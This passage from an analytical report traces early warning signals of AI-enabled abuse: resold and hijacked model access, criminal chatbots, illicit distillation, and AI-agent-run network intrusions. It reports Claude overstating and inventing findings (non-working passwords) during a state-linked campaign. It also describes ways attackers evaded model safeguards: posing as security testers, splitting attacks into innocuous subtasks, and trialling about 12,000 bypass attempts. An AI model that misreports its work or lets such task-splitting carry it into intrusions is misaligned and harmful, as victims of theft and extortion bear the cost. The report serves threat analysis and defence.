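- 2019, before: criminals use an imitation voice to take €220,000 from an energy firm. This came too early to show when such fraud would grow.
- Early 2024, before: a fake video meeting costs Arup about $25 million.
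- October 2024, before: UNODC identifies more than ten suppliers of deepfake software to scam groups.
- May 2025, during: Telegram removes Huione's marketplace, and sellers move to rivals.
- August 2025, during: Anthropic reports a bot for romance scammers with over 10,000 monthly users.
- 2025, during: Chinese-language laundering networks reach nearly 1,800 active wallets.
- February 2026, during: OpenAI describes a scam that automates its first conversations with victims.
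- April 2026, during: AI personas on one studio's dating apps talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.
- April 2026, during: the FBI publishes its first separate figure for AI-related losses, covering the previous year.

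## Stolen and resold access to AI models

The studio behind the fake dating apps got Claude through resellers because Anthropic does not offer its models in China. Other people want resold access because an AI company has banned them, because they have used up the allowance on a paid plan, or because someone else's account will cost them less. Resold access is easy to supply because software reaches most commercial models with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the model at that customer's expense.

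Resellers get access by stealing keys or by opening accounts under false identities, often with fake or stolen payment cards. Many then run a proxy, a service that passes customers' requests through a large pool of accounts. The customers never see the keys, and a ban on one account hardly affects them. Anthropic examined one account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

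Thieves who use stolen keys make other people pay for their AI use, just as spammers who used open relays made other people pay for delivery. In the break-even formula, c is close to zero for a thief who resells stolen access, so almost any price is profitable once the thief has covered the cost of finding keys.

### The first hijacked cloud accounts

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), published in May 2024 by the cloud security company Sysdig, described the first documented case. Attackers broke into a system running outdated web software and stole the login details for its owner's cloud account. Large cloud providers host AI models for their customers, and the attackers looked for Claude. They also had a script that could test stolen credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's.

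Sysdig had only indirect evidence that the attackers meant to sell the access. The attackers' script referred to a free program for sharing many model accounts through one proxy, and requests matching this program appeared during the attack. Brucato acknowledged that the attackers might have wanted training data instead.

Brucato calculated that such an attack could cost the victim $46,080 a day. At the time, Claude 2 cost an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), and a customer could use up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, which comes to $32 a minute. The daily figure is a maximum, not a measured loss, because it assumes the thief uses the account at its limit around the clock. Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks.

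Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that requests from hijacked accounts rose tenfold in July 2024, and that the number of internet addresses involved doubled over the first half of the year. Requests grew much faster than addresses, so a few heavy users or one busy proxy could account for much of the increase.

Most of the requests Sysdig saw were for role-play, according to the news site CyberInsider, and many of the attacks came from countries under sanctions, such as Russia, where people could not easily buy access. The early customers were not mainly hackers, so a forecaster who looked only for demand from professional criminals would have missed this market.

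### Storm-2139

Microsoft took the first well-documented legal action against a group of resellers, which it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group entered customers' accounts using login details the customers had accidentally left in public places online, and altered the AI services to bypass their safeguards. It then resold the access with instructions for making forbidden content, much of it sexual images of celebrities. The news site CyberScoop reported that people used the hijacked accounts to make thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules.

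Creators in the group wrote the tools, providers adapted and sold them, often at several levels of service and price, and users made the images. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four of them, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

After the court papers became public in January, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One sender described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and suggested that the thieves might have taken millions of dollars' worth of service. The sender had a reason to make others look bad, so the numbers are weak evidence. Microsoft took the quarrels as a sign that its lawsuit would deter people. The quarrels suggest that the group was in trouble, but its customers could still have moved to another proxy.

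### WormGPT and its imitators

There is better price data for criminal chatbots than for stolen keys. In 2023, sellers on criminal forums began to advertise AI models that would not refuse to write malicious software and phishing emails. WormGPT became the most famous. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of the listings were for such chatbots, and they advertised 14 different services.

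The first listing appeared on 12 April 2023, and the number rose from two to 12 during July and August. One seller posted 11 of the 25 listings, which makes the rise less impressive. Most monthly subscriptions cost between $65 and $199, and WormGPT cost €109. One service charged 78 cents for 50 messages. Lin and colleagues noted that even the most expensive subscription was half the price of a ready-made computer worm, which sold for $399. This comparison makes the chatbots look like better value than they are, because their buyers still have to produce a finished product themselves.

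Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, these received 84 payments worth $28,325. That suggests fewer than a hundred customers, even though newspapers around the world were writing about the product. The payments are good evidence that people wanted a criminal chatbot, but they may not be revenue from a working product. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access to any of them, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

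Most of the services that worked added little to a model someone else had built. Several used OpenAI's models, and others used free models with few safeguards. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained were still running. Three had stopped because OpenAI, for ordinary business reasons, had retired the old models they relied on, and two had lost their websites. Yet 24 of the 25 listings were still up, and WormGPT's shop was still open in June 2024, months after its makers had announced its closure. A count of adverts would therefore have suggested a stable market, even though more than half of the services had disappeared.

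Paid services also had free competitors. Lin and colleagues found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can publish a chatbot. Those on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular harmless ones. Criminal chatbots had become a commodity almost at once, but because they were free, sellers could earn little from them.

### Was the alarm of 2023 false?

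*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines what members of criminal forums did with AI. The researchers gathered 97,895 threads from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of such forums, all of which matched AI-related search terms and had started between November 2022 and December 2025. They sorted the threads by topic with software and analysed 3,203 closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

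The study found a lot of talk about criminal chatbots but very little use of them. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future and posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime in general terms. Hardly anyone described a success. The developers of one much-publicised chatbot eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results from a free model. Interest declined from early 2024.

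Ordinary AI models were more useful to forum members, mainly for routine programming by people who could already program. Beginners got little from them because they could not tell which part of the code was wrong. Criminals had also long been able to buy or copy ready-made scripts. AI made more of a difference in businesses that were already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also concluded that safeguards were working better than their reputation suggests. By late 2024, a way around them typically lasted a week or less, too short a time to build a business on.

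The security company Group-IB takes the opposite view and calls AI "core infrastructure" of crime. It counted 23,621 opening posts about AI and 298,231 replies on criminal forums in 2025. But it also reported more than 300,000 replies in 2023, so discussion had not grown in two years. Group-IB also sells protection against the threats it describes. Hughes and colleagues read the posts as well as counting them, so their account is more convincing on whether forum members found AI useful.

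Hughes and colleagues could see only open forums, so they may have missed skilled criminals who work in private groups or don't want to share a profitable method. They reply that a useful tool would by now have produced a visible trade in add-ons, guides and support, as earlier tools did. That argument is reasonable for the forums, but it hardly applies to gangs that build their own tools.

The study also suggests that a decline in forum threads can't be interpreted without reading the posts. Threads about criminal chatbots declined because the products disappointed people. Threads about using AI to write articles for spam websites also declined, but Hughes and colleagues think this was because members had worked out what to do and no longer needed to discuss it.

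The alarm was wrong about criminal chatbots, which never became a sizeable business, but closer to the truth about criminal demand for AI. Threads about reselling OpenAI credits had begun to multiply a few months after the first wave of excitement about ChatGPT, and forum members kept trading accounts on mainstream services after they lost interest in WormGPT. The people who most wanted to misuse AI had concluded that mainstream models were the best. Anthropic later found thieves using one company's stolen AI key for about three weeks to break into other companies.

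Hughes and colleagues extended their study to July 2026 and found that, from January, members adopted Claude for everyday programming on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing. Fake offers of cheap Claude access, in which the seller takes the money and delivers nothing, also increased. These scams are a sign of demand, because swindlers advertise what people are already trying to buy.

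Prices could be a better guide than posts. Hughes and colleagues suggest that what sellers charge to get round safeguards would show how well those safeguards work. They quote a forum seller who asked $1 for a fake nude image in 2023, about three times the average price on nudification sites a year later. But this is only one advert, and there seems to be no published price index for resold model access like the Cambridge index for social media accounts.

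### Distillation

The largest known buyers of illicit access are AI companies, which use it for distillation, or training one model (the "student") on the answers of a stronger one (the "teacher"). Developers routinely distill their own models because it is much cheaper than training from scratch. Anthropic calls large, covert campaigns to copy another company's model without permission "illicit distillation". It attributes such campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies, and gave figures for five of them in September 2026.

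| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

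The daily averages are calculated from the other columns. The periods differ because Anthropic measured each campaign separately, so the totals are not a ranking of how much each company took over the year.

Earlier disclosures give an idea of the growth. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). In June it told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). That count covers 22 April to 5 June (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic*, 2026), or about 640,000 exchanges a day. The later total of 151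 million covers some of the same weeks, so it should not be added to the 29 million.

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds day and night, which no human customer would produce. Moonshot's traffic was much harder to spot, with almost 300,000 requests spread across 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six a day from each. A limit on use per account would have caught only the Alibaba campaign, which is why Anthropic tries to connect accounts to the organisation behind them.

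A trial run in these campaigns could serve as an early signal. Before a larger campaign, one company, which Anthropic did not name, sent just over 12,000 requests that each tried a different way of getting past Anthropic's protections. Most failed, and the company then used the ones that had worked. An AI company that noticed many varied, mostly unsuccessful attempts from related accounts would have some warning, though Anthropic did not publish how much time passed between the trial and the larger campaign. The trial was also small, at less than a tenth of the average daily traffic from Alibaba.

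Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Someone had evidently prepared the second pool in advance, much as merchants who sold Twitter accounts kept them in stock for months. A large group of similar, mostly idle accounts may therefore be an early sign of resale, while a quick recovery after a ban confirms that the buyer has a well-stocked supplier. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If several companies rely on the same few proxy services, blocking those services may disrupt all of the companies, though new services seem easy to set up.

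Besides selling access, proxy operators often save their customers' conversations with the model without asking and sell them as training data. SenseTime bought such records, according to Anthropic. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not its own. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect conversations, which is plausible, though the evidence is circumstantial. An operator who also earns money from conversations can sell access below cost, so unusually cheap access may be a sign that the operator is collecting them.

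### Whether distillation is abuse

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published Chen and Zhang's article in June. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who said distillation is a common technique across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic named SenseTime three months later.

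The US government sided with Anthropic on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation campaigns going back to late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies called distillation a legitimate and useful technique but objected to its covert use on an industrial scale (gHale, 2026, *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies*). China dismissed the claims (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

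Five companies appear on both the agencies' list and Anthropic's, which is some corroboration, but the agencies may have relied partly on what AI companies told them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has not released the data behind its attributions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

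Tian's argument is strongest against the idea that learning from a competitor's output is wrong in itself. Reasonable people disagree about that, and the dispute is partly about contracts and trade. His argument does not cover customers' privacy or the stolen cards and keys, whose owners are victims whatever one thinks of distillation. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, including working passwords and confidential company documents. On that evidence, the campaigns are abuse because of how the companies got access and what they did with other people's data.

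By that standard the trade is industrialised. A proxy spreads its setup costs over many customers, separate suppliers provide accounts, access and transcripts, and traffic resumed after a mass ban. Unlike spam, the trade has a few very large buyers, so half a dozen companies could change its volume within weeks. Volume is also a poor measure of harm. Anthropic's own research found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can significantly improve a model, so a campaign too small to stand out could still succeed.

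### Dated signals

This report dates the rise in hijacked access from July 2024, when Sysdig recorded a tenfold increase. It dates distillation from spring 2026, although the US agencies trace distillation to late 2024.

Stolen and resold access:

- About 2023, before: forum threads about reselling OpenAI credits increase.
- May 2024, before: Sysdig describes stolen cloud accounts and a program for sharing them, two months ahead of the rise.
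- July 2024, during: requests from hijacked accounts rise tenfold.
- December 2024 to February 2025, during: Microsoft sues Storm-2139 and names four people.
- January to July 2026, during: fake offers of Claude access increase on criminal forums.

Criminal chatbots, for which no large rise in use had followed by July 2026:

- July to August 2023: listings rise from two to 12. This was a false alarm.
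- March 2024: 24 of 25 listings are still up, but only four of nine services work. This signal misled.

Distillation:

- February 2026, before: Anthropic reports 16 million exchanges by three companies.
- Date unpublished, before a larger campaign: one company tries out about 12,000 requests. Only Anthropic could see this.
- May to July 2026, during: Alibaba's traffic peaks at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.
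- Date unpublished, during: Alibaba moves to a second pool of accounts after a ban.

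## AI-run network intrusions

Breaking into an organisation's network has usually been a targeted attack in Herley's sense, because someone skilled had to study each network, find a way in, identify valuable data and turn it into money. Ready-made tools sped up individual steps, but a person chose what to do next. AI agents can now make many of those choices. Anthropic described an agent working this way for a lone criminal in August 2025 and for a state-linked group that November. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every kind of attacker it investigated.

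### One criminal and 17 organisations

The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. Anthropic estimated that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. An attack went roughly like this:

1. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems on the internet for weak ones.
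2. It helped the operator get into a network and collected more passwords there.
3. It copied the victim's data and sorted out the parts that might bring in money.
4. It studied the victim's finances, worked out a ransom and wrote a note that quoted the victim's own figures.

Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with a deadline of two or three days. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the people named in the data. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

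As an invented example, suppose a skilled intruder costs $100 an hour and spends 40 hours on each target, so c in the break-even formula is $4,000. At a ransom of $75,000, about one target in 19 has to pay for the attacker to break even. If an agent does nine-tenths of the work and costs little to run, c falls to about $400, and about one in 190 is enough. Organisations that were too small or too unlikely to pay then become worth attacking.

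### The state-linked campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

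The group's operators chose the targets. Their software then split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The operators approved the main transitions, such as from finding a weakness to exploiting it, and decided what data to keep.

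In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes checking its findings. Even at ten minutes of checking for each hour of Claude's work, one person could have supervised six such attacks at once.

Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors are probably a bigger obstacle for spies than for criminals, because a spy needs a particular ministry's files, while a criminal whose agent fails on one company can try another.

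The group relied mostly on free security-testing tools and focused its own programming on connecting them to Claude. Anthropic concluded that others could do the same and predicted that the method would spread.

### Ten months to spread

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the method had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". That was 13 months after its report on the extortionist and ten months after its report on the state-linked group. The method spread in less time than that, since the new cases dated from December 2025 to August 2026. A lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks was using such methods by spring 2026.

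| Reported | Operator | Organisations targeted | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One extortionist | At least 17 | Not published |
| November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful |
| September 2026 | Russian-linked espionage group | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| September 2026 | Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | About 50 | At least 3 |
| September 2026 | French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |

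The main change was that one person could now run a campaign on the scale of the state-sponsored group's, though the campaigns did not become much larger.

Public agent frameworks, such as PentAGI, helped attackers by giving an AI model the tools and structure to carry out a security test from start to finish. The state-sponsored group had built its own framework, but several later attackers downloaded public ones. One of them, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days by repeating an approach that had already worked. Some attackers also ran their agents on stolen keys.

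Unlike Mirai's source code, agent frameworks have no single release date to measure lead time from, and legitimate security testers use them too. They were available before AI-run intrusions spread, since in November 2025 The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described such off-the-shelf tools as easy to get.

Anthropic's finding does not show how many attackers work this way, because the company chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical of misuse. Anthropic also supplied the 2026 evidence that confirmed its own 2025 prediction.

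### Automation and fast recovery

Anthropic found several operators whom it suspected of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. The operators used their own tools but followed much the same steps. They obtained a login, tested it, used it to reach further systems, copied the data, and then extorted its owner or sold it.

AI agents sped up most of these operations. One operator's software searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. In another case, attackers stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These tokens let the holder into an account without a password. In a third case, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

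The affiliates also chose victims that gave them access to other organizations' data. One operator broke into a software provider and obtained data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers, so a single intrusion created many chances to demand payment.

The Russian-linked group shows how automation can speed up recovery after detection. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected its malware. When they found any, they altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it, then prepared it for use again. People stepped in mainly to refine the process.

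Detection normally takes up an attacker's time, because someone has to write replacement software. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", this burden now falls on defenders, but it did not publish how long a rebuild took. Attackers can also recover more easily from detection than from a takedown, because rewriting software does not bring back lost servers.

People kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including which targets to attack and how to make money from the results. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. Automation therefore increased the number and speed of attacks more clearly than the damage from each one. Extortion still depends on the victim deciding to pay, and agents have not obviously made that more likely.

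### What 832 banned accounts showed

Individual cases cannot show whether attackers as a whole are changing. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked at 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, included only those banned accounts with enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

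They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, built from three parts:

- the threat the user seemed to pose;
- how much the model contributed to the harm;
- the harm that resulted or could have resulted.

Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead. Suppose an inexperienced user accidentally builds a working attack tool and scores 0 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 20 for potential harm. Multiplying gives 0, but adding gives 50. Anthropic wants to notice such a user before there is a victim. The disadvantage is that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

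The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests for help building attack tools fell by 12%, while searches for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic improved its detection of hacking after the state-linked campaign, during the second half of the study, and a system tuned to find agents inside networks will find more of them. Selecting well-documented accounts could have had a similar effect if investigators recorded more detail about dangerous users. The rise therefore suggests that attacks grew, but it does not measure how fast.

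The study's more useful result is that two measures investigators often use to judge attackers, technical skill and the number of techniques used, are weak signs of danger. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Each measure alone would account for less than 8% of the variation in risk.

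The state-sponsored group from November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, though several low-risk accounts used more techniques. According to Guru and colleagues, the group differed because its agent linked the stages of an attack and decided what to do next. Using an agent was not unusual in itself, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

This conclusion relies heavily on evidence from one attacker. ATT&CK has no category for an agent that chains steps together, so the researchers could not count this behaviour across all 832 accounts. Their best countable marker was lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. That fits the idea that work inside a live network matters more than preparation, but a gap of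 about ten points leaves plenty of overlap.

### How far to trust the labs' reports

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from a company that sells the model involved and decides which cases to publish. Anthropic's November 2025 report drew the sharpest criticism. Security companies usually publish the web addresses, file fingerprints and tools linked to an attack so that others can search their own networks for them. The Stack quoted several specialists who complained that Anthropic had provided none of this. Without these details, other organizations could not check the findings or use them to defend their networks.

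Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. He had a stake too, since Meta published open models.

Researchers also doubted the claim that Claude did 80–90% of the work, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* described a similar split. Anthropic inferred Claude's autonomy from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. This measure can understate the human contribution, because choosing a target may take one message but matter more than the next thousand.

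The critics were right that no outsider could verify the campaign, but that is a weak reason to think it did not happen. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity had published technical evidence that another group, believed to be linked to China, was using language models. The evidence included the group's nonsensical decisions, which resemble the errors Anthropic reported. A company advertising its model would also have little reason to say that the model invented passwords.

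Anthropic has since addressed part of the criticism by including internet addresses and other identifiers for several groups in its September 2026 report. In July, Microsoft had described one of the Russian-linked group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi. Outsiders still cannot check the 80–90% figure.

### More flaws found, but how many used?

If agents were making intrusions much cheaper, attackers might be exploiting many more software flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching for flaws caused most of the increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

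Because the total number of flaws has doubled, that share, if steady, means twice as many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. At 1.4%, about 1,400 flaws would have been exploited by mid-November, some 900 of them since June. But Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines several lists, had counted only 674 by the end of August, about the same monthly pace as in the first half. Either exploitation jumped in the autumn or the share had fallen below 1.4%.

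Other counts differ on the trend. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) compared the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Google's figures, reported by Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, compare monthly averages.

| Source | Comparison | Recorded flaws | Newly exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, serious flaws only | 2025 against 2024 | – | Up 105%, from 71 to 146 |
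| Garrity, for VulnCheck | First half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Rapid7, serious flaws only | Second quarter of 2026 against a year earlier | Up 100%, from 4,268 to 8,539 | Steady at about 40 |
| Woollacott, for Google | January to August 2026 against 2025 | More than doubled during 2026 | Up 71%, from 10.5 to 18 a month |

Google counted far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck did, so the two probably use different standards of proof. Google also found only a modest rise in zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, from eight a month to 11. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), which covers Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports a significant increase in the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency lists as known to be exploited. Tenable and Anthropic both supplied data for Verizon's study, so its findings on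 attackers' use of AI are not independent of Anthropic's.

Exploited flaws have generally increased, but more slowly than recorded ones. Most of the growth in recorded flaws reflects how many people are searching. Zero Day Clock adds that more organisations may now issue official identification numbers for flaws, which would raise the recorded count but not the exploited one, so it does not calculate a ratio of the two. Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, so by this measure they were no more dangerous than other flaws.

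Garrity concluded that fears about AI-assisted discovery of software flaws went beyond the evidence, and singled out Anthropic, which had announced 23,019 findings from a programme that uses its strongest models to search for flaws. Only 126 had become published records by mid-2026, and attackers had exploited one. Publication lags behind discovery because software makers need time to prepare a fix. (VulnCheck sells data on exploited flaws.) Garrity's objection to treating the number of findings as a measure of danger is fair, but it has little bearing on intrusions, since most of Anthropic's cases relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

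Rapid7's investigators likewise found that many incidents still began with known, unfixed weaknesses. A list of exploited flaws does not record whether an agent did the work or how many organisations each flaw was used against, so the count stays the same if an attacker tries one old flaw on 50 companies instead of five.

The speed of exploitation may be more informative. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. About 200 flaws showed evidence of exploitation within a month of publication, roughly the same number as in earlier periods, so the shorter median did not come from a surge of immediate attacks.

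Counts of public attack code are a poorer guide. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 samples and write-ups by mid-August, which puts 2026 on course to exceed 2025 by about 40%. But fake AI-written samples had become common, and when VulnCheck rejected an entry, it was usually because the entry contained no attack code.

### Dated signals

No one seems to have published a count of AI-run intrusions. This list dates their rise from December 2025, when the earliest cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report began.

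- August 2025, before: Anthropic reports that one criminal used an agent in attacks on at least 17 organisations.
- November 2025, before: Anthropic reports the state-linked campaign and predicts that the method will spread.
- November 2025 at the latest, before: off-the-shelf tools for automating attacks are easy to obtain.
- March 2025 to March 2026, before and during: the share of banned accounts with medium or higher risk rises from 33% to 56%, partly perhaps because detection improved.
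- Spring 2026, during: a lone hacktivist runs a campaign against 42 organisations.
- January to June 2026, during: the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation falls to 80 days.
- September 2026, during: Anthropic reports the method among every class of attacker it investigated.
- January to November 2026, during: recorded flaws reach more than twice the 2025 total. As a measure of attacks, this misled.

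## Which signals came early and which misled

The table shows whether each signal first appears in the evidence before, during or after the rise in volume in each of the eight cases, using the starting dates from the earlier sections. The content-farm column covers AI songs, because outsiders measured little about cheap articles before their volume rose. Nobody has dated the rise of bot networks as a whole, so that column combines the Mirai botnet with the older trades in infected computers and fake accounts.

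"Unseen" marks signals that only the abusers, or companies they dealt with, could have noticed at the time. "No record" means no source reports the signal, possibly because nobody looked.

| Signal | Spam | AI songs | Robocalls | Bot networks | Nudification | AI scams | Resold access | AI intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts supplied separately | Before | Before, unseen | During | Before | Before | Before | Before | Before |
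| Low or falling cost per attempt | Before | Before, unseen | Before | Before | Before | During | No record | Before |
| Commission for promoters | After | Not used | No record | During | During | No record | No record | No record |
| Testing against defences before launch | After | No record | Unclear | No record | No record | No record | Before, unseen | During |
| Stockpiled accounts or phone numbers | No record | Before, unseen | During | During | During | No record | During | No record |
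| Manuals and customer support | After | No record | No record | During | No record | No record | During | No record |
| Quick recovery after enforcement or detection | Before | Before, unseen | During | During | During | During | During | During |
| Counts of complaints, victims' reports or losses | Before | During | During | No record | During | During | No record | No record |

Thirteen of the eighteen cells marked "before" are in the first two rows. Ready-made parts came before the rise in seven cases, and low or falling costs in six. The two rows overlap, since a free part also lowers costs. The lead time ranged from about two weeks for Mirai's published code to more than a decade for cheap phone calls. A forecaster could have used these signals to identify which abuses might grow, but not to predict when.

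Commission, manuals and customer support were never the first signs. Promoters will work for commission only if the product already sells, and sellers write manuals only once they have customers. Support for Zeus, a program for robbing online bank accounts, grew out of the trade in copies of it. Collier and colleagues describe how its sellers charged several thousand dollars a copy after it appeared in 2007. Someone then leaked the source code, which made selling copies unprofitable, and people in the trade began charging customers a monthly fee to set up and maintain the program.

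Stockpiling and testing tend to come before a particular campaign rather than before the whole industry. Merchants registered Twitter accounts months before selling them, but the trade in accounts was already established by then. In the testing row, the "before" for resold access is weaker than the others because it refers to a trial that preceded one distillation campaign, whose date is unpublished. Robocalls are marked "unclear" in the same row because nobody knows how many silent calls are tests.

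Quick recovery is usually a late signal because it can appear only after someone has tried to stop the abuse. Complaints came early only for spam, and even then the messages in the FTC's mailbox did not show that growth was about to speed up.

Four of the seven "before" cells in the first row (spam, bot networks, nudification and AI scams) could change to "during" if the rises began earlier than the dates used here.

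### Signals that misled

Several signals misled because they tracked one route while abusers moved to another. This happened with open relays for spam, app store searches for nudification apps, and signatures on robocalls.

Other signals were counts of things that cost almost nothing to produce, such as adverts for criminal chatbots, AI-written articles and fake samples of attack code. These counts can rise without more people being harmed or more money changing hands.

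Descriptions of an attacker's skill are unreliable too. In *A "sophisticated attack"?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as a sophisticated attack, and argue that people have incentives to describe ordinary events this way. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the thief was highly skilled. Anthropic's study of banned accounts also found that skill was a weak sign of danger.

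### Where the cases differ

Most of these abuses take money from victims or customers, so payment records can show how much they earn. These records are less useful for influence agencies, whose clients pay regardless of the effect, and for distillation, where the copying company gains training data instead of money.

Legality affects who can see the signals. Demand Media published its finances because it was a lawful company with shareholders, and DeepNude's creator sold it openly. Hijacking accounts and breaking into networks were crimes from the start, and most of the early evidence about them came from AI companies and security firms, which chose what to publish.

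Choke points seem to affect how long a rise lasts more than when it begins. Car-warranty calls, visits to eHow and undressing requests to Grok all fell after a single regulator or company acted. Closing Huione's marketplace and putting pressure on nudification sites' card payments had much less effect, because the sellers had alternatives.

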